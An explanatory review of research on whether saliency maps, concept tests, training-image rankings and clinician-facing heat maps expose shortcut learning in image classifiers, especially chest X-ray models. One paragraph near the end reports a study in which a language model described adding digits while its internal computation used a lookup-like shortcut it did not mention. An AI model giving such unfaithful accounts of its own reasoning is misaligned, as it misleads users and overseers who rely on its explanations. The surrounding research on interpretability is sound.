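
The maps failed for the blur even when the researchers knew what to look for. Their similarity to the perfect map was between 0.13 and 0.21.

For images without the cue, three of the four methods drew noticeably different maps for flawed and sound networks, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which are weak on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use. They nevertheless conclude that the maps give no warning. Two sound networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, but the published tables don't include that comparison. The engineer also has only one network, so she has nothing to compare its maps with. The measurement doesn't settle whether the maps contain a trace of the flaw that nobody knows how to read. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply to the study, argues that some post hoc explanations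 may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

### Testing a concept by name

A saliency map marks pixels. Concept-based tests ask about something with a name, such as "hospital tag". The best-known of them is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. It works on a finished network:

1. Collect images that show the concept and images that don't.
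2. Run both groups through the network and record the activity in one of its hidden layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by that activity. Its weights form a vector that points from "without the concept" towards "with the concept".
4. Compute how fast the score of a class rises when the hidden activity moves a little way along that vector.

Unlike a saliency map, TCAV can in principle deal with a cue spread across the whole image, because its vector describes a property rather than a place. But the user has to think of the concept and find examples of it before running the test.

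For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used concepts that a radiologist would check, namely the finger joints, the wrist and the two bones of the forearm. A radiologist annotated these regions, and the researchers used 325 images for each concept. They trained each linear classifier 100 times to guard against chance results. When they also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the flawed networks relied on them. It struggled with the blur, even when they tested for it directly. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, the results for flawed and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable, so they did not reveal that a network was also using a tag. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the maps.

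Some later methods try to find the concepts automatically. One of them, ACE, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and treats each group as a concept, so it can't find a concept that it never isolates as a segment. When the researchers ran its segmentation step on their altered images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

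### Ranking the training images

Another approach explains a prediction by the training images that contributed most to it. Influence functions estimate how much the error on a test image would change if one training image counted for more:

influence(test image, training image) = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error on an image with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. H⁻¹ accounts for how the remaining weights would readjust. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed it on a linear model trained to imitate the network. The outputs of the two models had a correlation of 0.87.

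Ranking the training images was the only approach that responded to all three cues, including the blur. When the researchers gave a flawed network a test image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had the cue. The engineer would still have to pick a test image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

The ranking can make a flawed network look better. A common quality measure is the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image. All the tagged training images were in the pre-puberty group, so when a pre-puberty test image also has the tag, more pre-puberty images rank near the top and the measure rises. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give people false confidence in the network.

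### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers then tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend it for use. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images. The researchers warned one group explicitly about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

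| Explanation | Sound, no hint | Flawed, no hint | Sound, hint | Flawed, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led participants to reject the flawed classifier without a hint. When participants were given a hint, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

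The explanations do seem to have caused some doubt. Without a hint, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the flawed classifier a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. For TCAV, the hint lowered the ratings of both classifiers and left the gap at one point. People who received the hint but no explanation rated the sound classifier below the flawed one, which suggests that one-point differences in these medians may be partly noise. A rating of 3 is also neutral, so an engineer who gave it to the flawed classifier had not found the flaw.

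### Why a map can miss an unknown cue

A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it has recognised there. If the map highlights a tag in an empty corner of an X-ray, the location reveals the cue because the corner contains nothing medical, but if the cue overlaps the anatomy, the map looks like that of a good model. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a heat map is only a measurement. They define an explanation as a hypothesis in words that lets people predict what the model will do with a new image.

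They tested such a hypothesis on a published model that estimates risk for colorectal cancer patients from microscope images of tissue. According to the existing account of the model, well-ordered tissue and organised immune cells lower the risk score. The researchers slid a window over the slides in small steps, so that a feature gradually came into view, and tracked how the score changed. In the example they show, the score rose when healthy glands came into view, and they often found very high scores for glands elsewhere. Immune cells raised the score in some places and coincided with low scores in others. The only prediction that held up consistently was that tumour cells mixed with fat cells raise the score. A Grad-CAM map highlighted the healthy glands, but the evidence against the account came from the change in score.

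Cues that have no specific location in an image are even harder for explanation maps to reveal. Blurring a picture's background changes every pixel in it slightly, and no single pixel matters much. Blurring also removes edges, which maps tend to mark. This is probably why blur scored low, and the same would apply equally to the contrast and sharpness that Zhang and colleagues studied in COVID-19 collections.

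Even a perfect map can't mark a cue that isn't in the image. Suppose a tag appears on 1% of the X-rays at the hospital that checks the model. If a reviewer looks at the maps for 50 random X-rays, there is a 60% chance that none of those X-rays has the tag. If the hospital doesn't use the tag, no number of maps will help. A map can also miss the cue if it is computed for the wrong class. To confirm a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain it and computing the map for the class that goes with it, but a reviewer has to know the cue to do either.

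People also tend to draw general conclusions that a single map can't support. *ExSum* (2022) points out that someone who sees a hospital's watermark highlighted in one X-ray will conclude that the model relies on the watermark in any X-ray that contains it.

### Maps that follow the image more than the model

The false alarms suggest that a map may reflect the picture more than the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on it should change. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains the network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real relationship between images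 and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

The researchers ran the tests on a large network for everyday photographs and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed as the researchers randomised the whole network. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative signs became random almost immediately, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

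A comparison with edge detectors explains much of this. An edge detector outlines sharp transitions in a picture without any training, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. To see why, the researchers worked out the gradient for a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter responses around it are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so a map of this network shows edges whatever the network has learned. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the gradient by the difference between the pixel and black, so bright areas tend to stand out.

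Guided Backpropagation did best in the 2022 tests when the researchers knew about the tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores on all three collections. Both results are consistent with a method that outlines anything with sharp edges, such as printed letters. A method can also pass the randomisation tests and still raise false alarms about the tag, as plain gradients did.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and again found that methods that leave the backward pass unmodified respond to randomisation. It also found that the outcome depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the tests to a newer type of image network, whose maps changed when its designers randomised the weights.

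### The watermark that the network had never seen

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined the bias towards conspicuous features directly in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so it was a cue to the class. In the second, half of each carried it, so it gave no information. In the third, no training picture had a watermark. They trained networks on each version and computed five kinds of attribution map for the same test pictures, with and without the watermark.

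The networks trained on the biased version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same bias and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on balanced data had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture.

The maps barely reflected this difference. In all three groups, the pixels under the watermark received about twice the average importance, and the same area without a watermark received about the average. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while its role in training, as a cue or as noise, accounted for 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks.

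The researchers then stored the same pictures with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high numbers. The pictures looked the same to people, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance, and Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three groups of networks. These methods evidently depend on the numbers stored in the file. This matters in hospitals too, because Zech and colleagues had found that one department's X-rays at Mount Sinai were stored with inverted colours.

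In another experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. The network relied strongly on this shortcut, with an AUC of 0.97 on pictures with the same bias and 0.64 on balanced ones. For four of the five explanation methods, the importance of lightness rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture, regardless of what the network had learned.

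A watermark can also matter to a network without being a shortcut. If it partly covers a dog, the network may use the watermark's shape to subtract it and recognize the dog more accurately. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A map that marks a suppressor as important is not wrong, but a reviewer who mistook the suppressor for a shortcut and stopped the network from using it would make the network worse.

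The study tested only one standard type of network and used each method's default settings. Its five methods did not include plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the two that had passed the 2018 sanity checks. The maps did give the watermark slightly more importance for the biased networks than for the balanced ones, too consistently for chance to explain. So they contain a little information about what the networks learned, but far too little for a person to see in one picture.

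### Do better maps mean better models?

Reviewers often use a map in the opposite way, as reassurance when it marks the right part of the body. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether that reassurance is justified in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They started by assuming that a network that generalises well will have maps that agree with an expert.

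They created the conditions for a shortcut in real X-rays. For detecting an enlarged heart, they combined images from the NIH and from PadChest in Spain. In training, 90% of the diseased patients came from PadChest, and in testing, 90% came from the NIH. For pneumonia, they linked the disease in the same way to the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and reversed the link in testing. Then they trained networks with several methods that discourage the use of areas outside a marked region of relevant anatomy. One method shuffled the pixels outside the region during training. Another, ActDiff, penalised the network if its internal activity changed when the outside pixels did. A third, GradMask, penalised large gradients outside the region.

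They measured each network's AUC and the overlap between its maps and the marked region. The overlap is the area inside both, divided by the area inside either, so 1 is a perfect match. The values below are for Integrated Gradients:

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
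| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Without the planted link, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 for the enlarged heart and 0.76 for pneumonia, so the shortcut greatly reduced performance. An AUC of 0.20 means the network usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones. Good maps and good performance did not go together in the X-rays. The best pneumonia network had the worst maps, and the best network for the enlarged heart had maps only slightly better than those of ordinary training. Maps and performance did go together in a toy dataset, where the task was to count crosses and the cue was a box in the corner.

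Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose whether a model has learned a shortcut. They think the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. This fits the finding by Zech and colleagues that most of a typical NIH X-ray contains traces of the hospital it came from.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. The datasets were small, and the reversal between training and testing was extreme. For pneumonia, the overlap never exceeded 0.17 for any network or type of map, so a relationship would be hard to detect. The average maps did contain a clue, because networks trained with the link between hospital and disease relied more on the patients' shoulders than networks trained without it. But the researchers could see this only because they had both kinds of network to compare.

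### A limit from mathematics

Some of these failures don't depend on the quality of a particular method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, two properties that their designers regard as strengths. A method is complete if the importance values of all features add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for a reference. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's importance depends only on its own effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

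The researchers prove that for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at detecting whether the model responds to small changes in a feature. Completeness fixes the total effect between the reference and the image, but it doesn't determine how the model behaves near the image.

For example, suppose that the marker that adds 4 points per unit of brightness up to 0.5 subtracts 4 points per unit above that, instead of having no further effect. For a fully bright marker, the gain and the loss cancel, so Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives it an importance of zero. A reviewer who relied on this value would conclude that the marker doesn't matter, even though dimming it by half would raise the disease score by 2 points.

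The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might still work on the networks that people train. The researchers also tested real models on eight standard datasets and found that the methods could fail there too. They propose instead to repeatedly change the feature and rerun the model. This is reliable, but it works only for a feature that somebody has thought of changing.

### Artificial cues, small networks and lay participants

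The planted cues were cruder than real ones, since nobody in a hospital pastes identical letters onto every image of one class, and the networks followed them in more than 85% of cases. This should have made them easier to find. A real cue is often fainter, and the network often combines it with genuine signs of disease. Viviano and colleagues used real cues, the hospital and the direction of the X-ray, although they strengthened the cues' link with disease. Their results were no more encouraging. Real shortcuts can be easier to find in one respect, because hospital cues often come in groups, and a reviewer who misses the compression may notice the marker.

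The size of the networks is a weaker objection. Adebayo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as well as their six-layer network, and hospitals have used models of similar size. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to any model that is flexible enough, so it also covers larger networks. These studies don't cover the current generation of large pretrained medical models. The way a network is trained may matter more than its size. Adebayo and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training produces gradients that don't mark the features a network relies on, and that training on images altered to fool the network avoids this. They tested only networks trained in the ordinary way.

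The user study's most serious gap is its choice of participants. None of the published participant categories identifies clinicians, and the task was to judge dog breeds. A radiologist knows where pneumonia appears on an X-ray and would find a highlighted shoulder odd. That expertise helps in spotting cues in the wrong place, but not blur or a scanner's traces inside the lungs. A later trial tested the question with clinicians.

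Adebayo and colleagues also tested only images. For text, they cite a similar experiment by Bastings and colleagues, who found that the success of an attribution method depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. Language models can also explain themselves in words, but those explanations can leave out what the model did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adding 36 and 59. Its internal activity combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the table. This is only one example, and the shortcut is harmless, but a user who relied on the model's explanation would not have learned about it.

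Newer audits of a network's internal features also tend to start from a known cue. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the automated auditor's instructions state that every collapsed lung in the training data comes with a chest drain, and list tubes, wires, image borders and text as typical spurious cues. The auditor can recognise a drain with that list, but its success is not evidence that it would find an unlisted cue.

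### Why maps have still found real shortcuts

Most of the shortcuts that maps have exposed in practice were already suspected or were discovered under favourable conditions, so they conflict with these results less than they seem to. DeGrave and colleagues suspected their data from the start, and in the LIME experiment with wolves and huskies, nearly half of the students mentioned the snow before they saw any explanation.

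The case of the horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag came closer to real discovery, because the software sorted thousands of maps without being told what to look for. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar find. A method that searches for the image areas that lower a model's score most when blurred showed that a model recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoon. In both cases, the cue was a visible object in the inspected images, and anyone could see that it was irrelevant.

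Clark and colleagues think the horse result should be re-examined, because explanation maps highlighted the watermarks in their own experiments whether or not the network used them. That criticism applies to the map but not to the conclusion. Lapuschkin and colleagues had edited pictures to confirm that the network used the tag, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, and the result of such an edit doesn't depend on the map that prompted it.

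Published successes also can't show how often maps fail, because researchers can't report a cue they never noticed. A fairer test would give reviewers a flawed model without telling them anything about it. Schirris and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, in which a researcher who doesn't know what a model is for tries to work out an explanation from scratch with the sliding window, then tests it on new data.

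## Do explanations warn the clinicians who use a model at a new site?

A clinician whose hospital has bought a model is better placed to notice its flaws than the people who rated the flawed dog-breed classifier, who had no patient in front of them and no expertise to draw on. She sees one X-ray at a time, often with a heat map beside the prediction, and she knows where pneumonia should appear. If the map highlights a collarbone, she can discount the prediction. The US Food and Drug Administration has counted on something like this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, it has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

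### An age predictor presented as a pneumonia predictor

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested this safeguard in a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read online vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which gave the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure.

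According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine vignettes came without a model and set the baseline. The next six showed a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one, and the last gave advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to also see a heat map on the X-ray.

The researchers created the biased model by training it to predict a patient's age and presenting its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. Patients of 80 or older got a high pneumonia score regardless of their condition. In the university's published examples, the standard model's map highlighted the left lung of a patient with pneumonia. The biased model's map, for a patient without pneumonia, highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because low bone density is a sign of old age. Some clinicians still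 diagnosed that patient with pneumonia.

Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points in accuracy is about one extra wrong judgement each. The maps recovered 2.3 points of that loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study is too small to show whether the maps had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss. It does rule out a full recovery, because accuracy with the maps was still clearly below the baseline.

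The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If every patient gets either a standard prediction or a biased one, the model without maps does more harm than good once about a fifth of patients get biased predictions (2.9 divided by 2.9 + 11.3). With maps, the threshold is about a third. The difference between the thresholds is no more certain than the 2.3 points. At a new site where the training hospital's habits don't hold, the share of patients who get biased predictions could be well above both thresholds.

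*Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, a news summary, quotes the researchers' conclusion that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI". In the University of Michigan's story, Jabbour says readers must understand both the heat map and the message it is meant to convey. A clinician has to know that the coloured area is what the model used, and then work out that bones could indicate a patient's age. Someone who sees a highlighted collarbone might just as easily conclude that heat maps are imprecise.

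The cue lay outside the lungs, which made the test easier for the maps, because a clinician is more likely to find such a cue odd than blur or traces left by a scanner. But the test was harder because the participants were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to object to a pneumonia prediction based on vertebrae.

### Testing the maps without the clinicians

The biased model's maps contained a warning, but the clinicians made little use of it. At a real new hospital, the maps may not contain a warning at all. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their classifiers from the NIH to Stanford and Hanoi, the classifiers kept their ranking ability, but their cut-offs no longer worked. The researchers measured whether anything in a map distinguishes a wrong prediction from a right one.

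They used two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each of 12 findings on every X-ray. The researchers counted a finding as flagged when its score exceeded the cut-off set on NIH data. Depending on the network and hospital, between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, so a reliable warning would have been very useful.

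A clinician is supposed to notice when a map lies in the wrong place. The researchers turned this into a number, which they call anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the map's total intensity inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

Software outlined the lungs and heart, and the chest region was a slightly enlarged area around them. Enrichment is the region's share of the map's intensity divided by its share of the image's area. If the region covers half of the image and holds 80% of the intensity, enrichment is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1, and a map centred on a marker in the corner has an enrichment well below 1. Dividing by the region's size accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

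They compared this signal with the model's own confidence. For each flag, they took the margin, which is the distance between the score and the cut-off in log-odds. As a second measure of confidence, they checked how far the model's score changed when they showed it the mirror image of the same X-ray. They judged each signal by an AUC, here the chance that a random correct flag gets a higher value than a random wrong one. For the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps, the results were:

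| Test images | Flags that were wrong | AUC of enrichment | AUC of the margin | Change from adding enrichment to both confidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At the NIH and Stanford, a map that lay mostly over the chest was no more likely to accompany a correct flag than a wrong one. For the transformer, the AUC of enrichment was between 0.52 and 0.54 at every hospital. Adding enrichment to the confidence measures did not help either network at any hospital, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011. This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small sample.

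The Hanoi row shows that the maps contained information there, but the combined detector got worse. The researchers had fitted it on NIH patients, as a developer would before selling the model. Among NIH flags with equal confidence, the more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were more often right. The detector had itself come to depend on its training context. When the researchers refitted it on local data, it gave enrichment a positive weight, but the gain was only 0.009 and could have been zero.

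Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of cases. The hospitals differed in which findings the network flagged, how concentrated the maps for those findings usually are, and how often the flags were wrong. Within single findings, the DenseNet's enrichment was close to useless at both hospitals, with a median AUC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. The researchers also point to the noisier NIH labels, which may have caused some correct flags to be scored as errors.

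Confidence was a modest but usable guide to which flags were wrong. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the DenseNet's flags with the largest margins would have cut the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have cut it to 50%. At the NIH, 65% of the flags selected by enrichment were wrong, slightly more than among all flags.

### Why a wrong prediction gets a normal-looking map

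For a network like the DenseNet, the mathematics gives part of the reason. Its last step averages each feature map A^k over the Z cells of the grid, multiplies the average by a learned weight w_k, and adds the results to a constant b. If M(cell) is the sum over k of w_k × A^k(cell), then

score = b + (1/Z) × sum over all cells of M(cell)

For this network, Grad-CAM is M with the negative values set to zero, multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect the picture. The map therefore shows how the score is spread over the image, so it can't serve as an independent check on the score. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true finding. Enrichment could still have helped, since it depends on where the evidence lies and not on how much there is, but in practice the location was a poor guide to whether the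 model was correct. The transformer has no such final step, and its results were no better.

The maps also often looked odd when the prediction was correct. Radiologists had outlined the disease on the Stanford X-rays. Among the outlined findings that the DenseNet flagged, the map's brightest point lay outside the outline in 31% of cases, so a clinician who rejected every such prediction would reject many correct ones. On a benchmark set of 520 findings, the DenseNet's brightest point fell inside the outline 58% of the time, compared with 89% for the points chosen by a separate group of radiologists.

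The usual display would not help with missed disease either, because there is no flag to explain. The DenseNet's maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives. This is typical of scores just below the cut-off, where the missed findings lay, so the margin between score and cut-off already captured the difference.

The maps did change between hospitals. For five of the six findings that could be compared at Stanford, the DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest than at the NIH. A hospital that tracked the average concentration over many patients might notice such a shift, but it could not tell from the shift whether the predictions had become less reliable, because the direction varied with the finding and the network.

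The study supports a narrower claim than its title. Enrichment reduces a map to a single number, and a radiologist might see things that it misses, such as a highlight on the wrong lung. The errors had many causes besides shortcuts, and an error over a faint shadow would not produce a map centred on a corner of the image. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, so either the network seldom relied on cues outside the chest or the maps did not show when it did. Chapagai and colleagues also did not show the maps to any readers.

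### Reader studies that separate the map from the prediction

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a positive result, as did 20 of the 22 that measured clinical usefulness.

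One of those positive results came mostly from the model's predictions rather than its explanations. Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade tumours from 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively. The review counts the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a benefit of explained AI, but 5.2 of the 6 points came with the prediction alone. The further gain with the map was one more correct scan for every five surgeons, which was not statistically significant. When surgeons changed a decision after seeing a map, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

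Other experiments that compared predictions with and without explanations had similar results. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. They became less accurate than they were with the simplest version, and their trust did not change. Natali and colleagues found no gain from showing 16 orthopaedists coloured saliency maps with the predictions.

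Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested what happens when the model is wrong, which is the case that matters for a shortcut. Two found that the explanation protected clinicians, two found that it made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Outside its main count, the review describes a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. The experimenters designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty saliency method can't be the cause. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

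There are positive results for maps too. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM to 99.9% when they reread the images with it. But the gain may come from the second reading or from seeing the model's prediction, which a highlighted nodule reveals. The model was also accurate, so the radiologists had few wrong predictions to reject.

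### Vignettes, training and other kinds of explanation

In a vignette study, clinicians can't examine the patient, order another test or wait a day, and no patient is harmed if they are wrong. Jabbour's clinicians also saw the biased model in half of their AI-assisted cases and had no time to learn how it behaved. Explanations might work better as a safeguard in real practice, though a doctor who has had months of good advice may also be less alert to bad advice. The review found only four studies in real or nearly real clinical use. In one, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians a model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps for suspected COVID-19 pneumonia, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Doctors who ignore a model avoid being misled by its shortcuts but also don't benefit from its maps. Another of the four, on narrowed neck arteries, reported better diagnoses at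 three centres.

Lack of training is a stronger objection to the JAMA result. A short course could teach clinicians that a map highlighting the bones should lower their confidence in a pneumonia prediction, but they may not know they need one. When 27 ophthalmologists judged six kinds of model output, they often overestimated their understanding. No study in the review followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learn when to trust a model. Training would help only where the map contains a warning, and Chapagai and colleagues found that the maps for wrong flags usually looked as plausible as those for correct ones.

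A wrong prediction with a plausible map seems to be the dangerous combination. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a user study of written and visual explanations, found that explanations improved performance when the explanation and the prediction were both correct or both wrong, and harmed it when only one was correct, for instance when a correct prediction came with an inaccurate explanation. A plausible map for a wrong prediction is the opposite mismatch.

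Other kinds of explanation might do better, and Ud Din and colleagues think the evidence supports this. The best-designed study they cite is an experiment by Mertes and colleagues, in which 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of saliency map and reported more understanding and trust. But the participants were not medical experts, and an explanation should not raise trust in a flawed model.

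The two protective results come closer to what a hospital needs. Cabitza and colleagues showed doctors either similar past cases or the arguments for and against a diagnosis, so they had to compare alternatives before deciding. Similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and arguments for and against improved both accuracy and the match between trust and correctness. These studies had 16 and 10 participants. In a third small study, by Gallée and colleagues, explanations based on typical examples and named attributes made six clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, both correct and incorrect.

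## Do methods that edit images or look inside the network do better?

Clinicians who saw heat maps beside a model's predictions had to notice, one patient at a time, when a map looked wrong. Newer methods suit an auditor who has the model, thousands of images and more time. The auditor can edit an image and record how the prediction changes, compare explanations across a dataset, or examine the network's internal parts. Saliency maps mostly helped people who already suspected a cue, so the newer methods would be a real advance if they helped the auditor find a cue that nobody had suspected.

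### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

DeGrave and colleagues used a generative network on their COVID-19 detectors, but it changed lungs, markers and borders together, so nobody could tell which change had reversed a detector's output. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor that takes a real chest X-ray and a written request such as "right upper lobe mass", and returns an X-ray of what looks like the same patient with a mass.

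The editor is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into images. It works in three steps:

1. Compress the X-ray and add random noise. A setting called strength controls the amount, from 0, which leaves the X-ray unchanged, to 1, which allows the largest change. The researchers chose 0.4.
2. Remove the noise gradually, steering each step towards an image that fits the phrase.
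3. Expand the result to a full-size X-ray.

Large shapes survive moderate noise, so the patient's build should stay much the same while details change. Cooke and colleagues removed the noise with the network from RoentGen, an existing generator trained on the X-rays and reports in MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. They did not train it further.

To judge the edits, the researchers took 100 X-rays with no reported findings and used the editor to add each of eight findings separately to each one, producing 800 images. Two readers each examined 400 of them without knowing what the editor had added. They recorded which of the eight findings they saw and could comment on anything that looked wrong. The researchers counted an image as realistic unless a reader remarked that it looked artificial. By this measure, 745 images (93%) were realistic.

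That test is lenient because an image passed unless a reader volunteered a complaint. The readers also saw no real X-rays, so we can't know how often they would have called a real one artificial. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too optimistic. Only one person read each image, and the paper describes the readers once as a resident and a radiologist and once as two board-certified radiologists.

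The readers found the requested disease in 89% of the images for pneumonia and in up to 99% for hernias and lung masses. They found emphysema in only 76% and small nodules in only 70%, and the researchers dropped both from the later tests.

The editor was worse at leaving the rest of the image unchanged. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images that were supposed to show only edema, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other finding, including hernias. The editor was trained on one hospital's records, so it probably adds whatever tended to accompany a disease there.

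Cooke and colleagues then used the editor to test four publicly available chest X-ray models. They took X-rays without findings, added one disease, and recorded how each model's scores for the other six diseases changed. They converted each score to a percentile of the scores that the same model gave to the whole collection, because the models score on different scales.

Adding one disease changed every model's scores for the others. ELIXR-B, a foundation model, reacted strongly to all the added diseases, and its percentiles for pneumonia and edema rose the most, by 58 to 75 points. Ark+, another foundation model, reacted least, but adding a lung mass still raised its percentiles for every finding by 20 to 58 points. The researchers conclude that the models use the presence of any disease as a shortcut for predicting the others.

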